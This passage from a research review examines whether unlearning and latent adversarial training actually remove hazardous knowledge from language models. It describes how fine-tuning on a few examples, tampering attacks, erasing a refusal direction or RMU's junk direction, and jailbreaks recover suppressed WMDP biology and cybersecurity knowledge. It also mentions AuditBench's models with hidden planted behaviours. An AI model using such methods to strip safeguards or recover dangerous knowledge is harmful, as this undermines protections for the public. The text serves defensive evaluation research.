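Sheshadri and colleagues then returned to unlearning Harry Potter, using a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also penalises the model for predicting the original text of the books. With LAT, the adversary perturbs the activations to make the original text likely, and the model learns to avoid that text despite the perturbations.

LAT lowered Familiarity, the score for unprompted references to the books, from 0.042 to 0.027 in the basic test and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the series. It also lowered Familiarity in separate tests that used Spanish, a jailbreak, and lines from the first book. The model's MMLU score fell by 1.7 percentage points.

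This is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. Familiarity favours methods that train a model to avoid the books' vocabulary, and this method did so even more directly than the original. The July paper does not include the trivia questions and probes from February, or a relearning test for Harry Potter.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested two methods of unlearning dangerous knowledge on Zephyr-7B, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), using the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text it should forget (the forget set) less likely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations for that text towards a fixed random pattern. With both methods, LAT perturbed the activations during training to try to restore the model's ability to predict the forget-set text.

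After unlearning, the researchers took two examples from the forget set, retrained the model on them up to 20 times, and recorded its best score at three checkpoints. A model cannot learn the answers to a thousand varied questions from two texts, so nearly all of the improvement must come from knowledge it already had. This avoids much of the ambiguity in the February relearning test.

They expressed the result as the share of the lost performance that came back:

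gap closed = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 37.4%, and retraining raised it to 63.0%. Retraining therefore closed (63.0 − 37.4) ÷ (62.5 − 37.4) = 25.6 ÷ 25.1, or 102%, of the gap, a full recovery. With LAT, the score fell further, to 26.9%, and retraining raised it to 55.4%, which closed 28.5 ÷ 35.6, or 80%, of the gap. The LAT model regained more points, but it started and finished at lower scores.

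The same calculation for all four pairs of models gives the following results.

| Method and subject | Gap closed without LAT | Gap closed with LAT | Points regained without LAT | Points regained with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 102% | 80% | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient ascent, cybersecurity | 92% | 76% | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| RMU, biology | 60% | 48% | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 45% | 35% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
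| Average | 75% | 60% | 15.7 | 15.9 |

The averages match the 74.7% and 59.9% that Sheshadri and colleagues report, apart from a rounding difference. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But models regained almost the same number of points with and without LAT. On average, the LAT models began 5.5 points lower and ended 5.3 points lower. LAT made the initial unlearning more thorough, and most of that advantage remained after retraining, but there is little sign that LAT slowed the recovery.

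Even the reduction in final scores is uncertain, because each score is an average of only three runs. For gradient ascent on biology, the final score was 63.0% without LAT (standard error 1.5 points) and 55.4% with it (standard error 3.8 points). The difference of 7.6 points is a little under twice its standard error, which is not conclusive with so few runs. For RMU on biology, the difference is smaller than its standard error. All four comparisons favour LAT, so it probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

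The side effects of adding LAT on general ability depended on the method. RMU with LAT scored 1.2 points lower on MMLU than RMU alone. Gradient ascent alone had badly damaged the model's general ability, and adding LAT repaired much of that damage, raising MMLU from 48.0% to 56.6%.

None of the four LAT models met the standard for removal, because two texts restored about a third to four-fifths of the lost performance. Sheshadri and colleagues called current unlearning techniques "surprisingly brittle".

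### Inside a model trained with LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they left the study of mechanisms to future work. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also found LAT hard to tune because its results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations. Casper and colleagues had reported similar trouble in March.

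In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three forms of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one with adversarial training on the representation of the prompt's words, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they computed a refusal direction, the average difference between the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They then erased this direction from the activations while the model ran and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

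When they erased each model's own direction, the LAT model refused 17% of the requests, the original 20% and the other adversarially trained model 38%. The difference between LAT and the original could be chance, but LAT clearly did worse than the other adversarial training. When they instead erased the original model's direction from all three, the LAT model was the most robust. The LAT model's direction was the most damaging to every model.

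Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions and make it harder to erase. LAT seems to have given the model a cleaner internal signal for refusing, which an attacker with access to the weights can find and delete more easily.

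This looks more like suppression than removal, since the LAT model stopped refusing most requests once the signal was gone. But the experiment counted refusals and did not check whether the answers contained accurate harmful information. It also tested only the untargeted method, and the targeted version might change a model differently.

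## October 2024 to 2026: editing where facts are stored, and later tests of removal

The July paper left open whether LAT removes the mechanism behind a behaviour or only blocks access to it. In Ewart's third paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that hold a fact and then trained only those parts. Ewart is the fourth of five authors, and the last is Gintare Karolina Dziugaite of Google DeepMind. Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who advised the first two papers, did not co-author this one, although the acknowledgements thank Casper for advice.

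### Looking a fact up and turning it into an answer

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each word. Earlier interpretability research suggested that these parts recall a fact in stages. When a model processes "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", MLPs in the early layers add stored facts about Woods, including that he plays golf, to the activations at his name. Heads and MLPs in later layers then pick out the sport and use it to predict the next word. Guo and colleagues call the first stage fact lookup and the second attribute extraction.

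If a developer changes only the extraction stage so that the model no longer finishes the sentence with "golf", the early layers still add golf to the activations. A differently worded question may then extract it through other parts of the model, and a little retraining may restore the original extraction. Neither method should work if the early layers stop adding golf.

Researchers usually locate a fact in a model by measuring how much each component affects the answer. Causal tracing does this by replacing a component's activations with those from an altered prompt, and attribution patching is a faster approximation. Guo and colleagues expected both methods to favour the components that extract facts, because these act most directly on the answer.

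To locate the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained probes at every layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose sharply (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). Probes would not work for more varied facts, which have too many possible answers. For those, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that most affected the answer through those components.

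The evidence that the usual methods pick out the wrong stage is mixed. In one comparison, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, as expected, but causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights.

### Editing athletes and other facts

Most of the experiments replaced a true fact with a false one. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the chosen components to minimise

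L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_SFT

The first term falls as the false answer becomes more likely, the second as the model answers more accurately about other facts, and the third as it predicts ordinary text better. The λs set the weight of each term. One dataset listed the sports of 1,567 athletes, and the other, CounterFact, contained more varied facts. The researchers edited 16 or 64 facts at a time in all three models.

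Nearly every choice of components to edit worked when questions had the same form as in training, but results differed on multiple-choice questions. After edits to facts about individual athletes, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer to these questions at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the others. They also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions.

Guo and colleagues also tested plain unlearning by training a model to stop linking basketball players to basketball. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, so lower is better in the first two columns of numbers.

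| Components trained | Completing the sentence | Multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the lookup stage worked far better than the two usual methods, but only about nine points better than training the whole model. The 11% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the model was avoiding the right answer. It could have done this by never choosing basketball for anyone, without forgetting any individual player.

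They tested relearning with a method from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Edits to the whole model, or even to randomly chosen components, were competitive with lookup edits on this test. The test didn't distinguish the methods on the other tasks. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% of the facts, whichever components had been edited. When the edits covered every player of one sport, every model regained all the facts, because a model that relearns the sport of half the players can infer the rest.

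Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by the usual methods, probes could still detect the original sport in some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They detected it least often after lookup edits, though training the whole model did about as well in Gemma-2-9B. This test somewhat favours lookup editing, since Guo and colleagues used similar probes to choose which layers to edit.

The paper makes a good case that an edit can change an answer and leave the fact in place. Its case for lookup editing as a remedy is weaker, because training everything often worked nearly as well. Both datasets also consist of short associations, such as a person and a sport. It is unclear whether expertise in virology or hacking has a lookup stage that anyone could isolate.

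### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger gave removal a precise definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been had the other year been correct. Writing Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

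I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They divided facts into five groups with little overlap, unlearned them all, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, so that the retraining would not supply the answers. They then computed

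recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The facts included the years of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that preserved the model's other abilities. This rate slightly overstates what survived because it counts lucky guesses, but it is still strong evidence of suppression. The study did not include LAT.

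For invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to removing them. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

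Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if each fact were hidden in a separate place in the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that retraining on a small set of only loosely related texts, such as public medical articles, could reverse unlearning.

### Why RMU is partly shallow

RMU had looked like one of the stronger methods in the July tests. That same month, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) examined how RMU worked in Zephyr-7B, which the LAT paper had also used. It found that when the model read hazardous text, RMU made it add a large component to its activations in a fixed, meaningless direction, which the paper called "junk", and the model then produced gibberish.

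They estimated the junk direction by averaging the difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's on hazardous prompts. When they prevented the RMU model from using that direction, it wrote coherently again. It also regained about 71% of its lost performance on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

Arditi and Chughtai conclude that RMU has a shallow part, which this change undoes, and a deeper part. In one example of the deeper part, the model without the junk gave a fluent but wrong answer to a virology question that the original model had answered correctly. They suggest that RMU repurposed neurons the model once used for this knowledge, but their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive. The missing performance could reflect real removal, or suppression that their change did not undo. Their work supports the view that unlearning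 is mostly, though perhaps not entirely, suppression, and it has no bearing on LAT.

### Tampering tests, and a poor result for LAT

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison to include unlearning with LAT. Ewart, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who had helped develop that method, all worked on the paper. The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology with 11 attacks. Five attacks worked through the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

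The table shows some of the methods' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The last column shows ratings out of 10 for the quality of the model's written answers.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
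| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Only TAR, a method designed to withstand tampering, kept accuracy low, and it left the model barely able to write. All the methods that preserved the model's usefulness failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points of accuracy.

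LAT did not help RMU here. Calculated from the table, the share of lost performance that returns is 70% (31 ÷ 44) for RMU alone and 84% (32 ÷ 38) for RMU with LAT. In the July paper, which used the same measure, LAT lowered this share. The comparison uses only one version of each model, and the one with LAT kept slightly more general ability, so it may just have undergone milder unlearning. Still, the result does not support LAT as a way of removing knowledge.

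Che and colleagues also showed that tampering attacks are useful for testing models whose weights are private. In 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack, so a developer can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what unknown jailbreaks might extract. When fine-tuning was compared with secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, the same was true for 60 of the 65 models.

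However, an attack that is too powerful can give misleading results. Some attacks optimise the numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these attacks can draw any information from a model, regardless of the unlearning method. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each attack to work on all questions, which leaves little room for the attack itself to supply individual answers.

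### Starting again with a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that fine-tuning can leave knowledge in a model even when it trains the model to match the outputs of one that never had that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's on both languages. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle because it still had much of its earlier Korean.

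They also distilled the oracle into a randomly initialised model, meaning they trained the new model to reproduce the oracle's outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The result suggested a remedy, which was to unlearn in the ordinary way and then distil the unlearned model into a new one. The new model copies the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. With some unlearning methods, its resistance to relearning approached that of a model trained without the unwanted data.

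Distillation into a completely new model is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage gives more robust unlearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing.

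Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by about 4.9%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The study strongly supports the claim that training on outputs suppresses knowledge. UNDO is an alternative to LAT, but the study did not test LAT.

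### Never learning it

In 2023 Casper proposed either curating the training data or using deep methods on a trained model. By 2025 he was at the UK AI Security Institute and was joint first author of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested the first option. The team filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

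O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with existing methods after pretraining. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, though it does not show that they cannot be taught it. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that good training material may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power.

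The study also tested adding LAT to circuit breaking, which is listed in the table above as representation rerouting. Circuit breaking retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Adding LAT made little difference overall, although it helped against some attacks through the prompt. Both versions quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The paper therefore supports the view that capabilities are suppressed rather than removed, but it favours filtering over LAT as the solution.

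A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as toxicity, which do not depend on precise knowledge. Other studies had found that models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after toxic text was filtered out of their training data. These results weaken the hope in Casper's original post that one approach could remove both facts and tendencies.

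### The position in 2026

Papers on new methods still report nearly complete forgetting. *BLADE* (2026) reduced the probability of the forgotten answers on TOFU to 0.01 or less while keeping general ability. But its relearning tests were small and used a single random seed. TOFU's facts are also taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

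Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four other unlearning methods on TOFU with eight kinds of adversarial prompt. On ordinary questions, three of the four methods produced results very close to those of a model that had never learned the facts. On the adversarial prompts, models treated with the four methods leaked the facts in 73 to 84% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

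These figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. In one case, an unlearned model invented occupations for an author's parents, and the grader scored the wrong answer 0.74. A human checker agreed with the grader on only seven of ten examples. Gupta and colleagues do not report a leak rate for a model that never learned the facts, so nobody can tell how many of the leaks were plausible inventions. Some leaks were clearly real, such as an exact answer naming a fictitious author's literary prize.

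The methods are hard to rank because they have been tested in different ways. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and measures for comparing them. On the evidence so far, filtering the pretraining data is the most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model, but it is little help once a model has been trained. Distillation after unlearning is then the most promising option, though its best results come from small models. RMU and LAT can make knowledge harder to reach, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can recover much of it.

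Ewart's own work has moved towards finding hidden behaviour. In 2026 he co-wrote AuditBench, which presents 56 language models with planted behaviours that they do not disclose. It tests detection rather than removal, but detection could make removal easier, because targeted LAT requires a developer to have some idea of what the hidden behaviour is.
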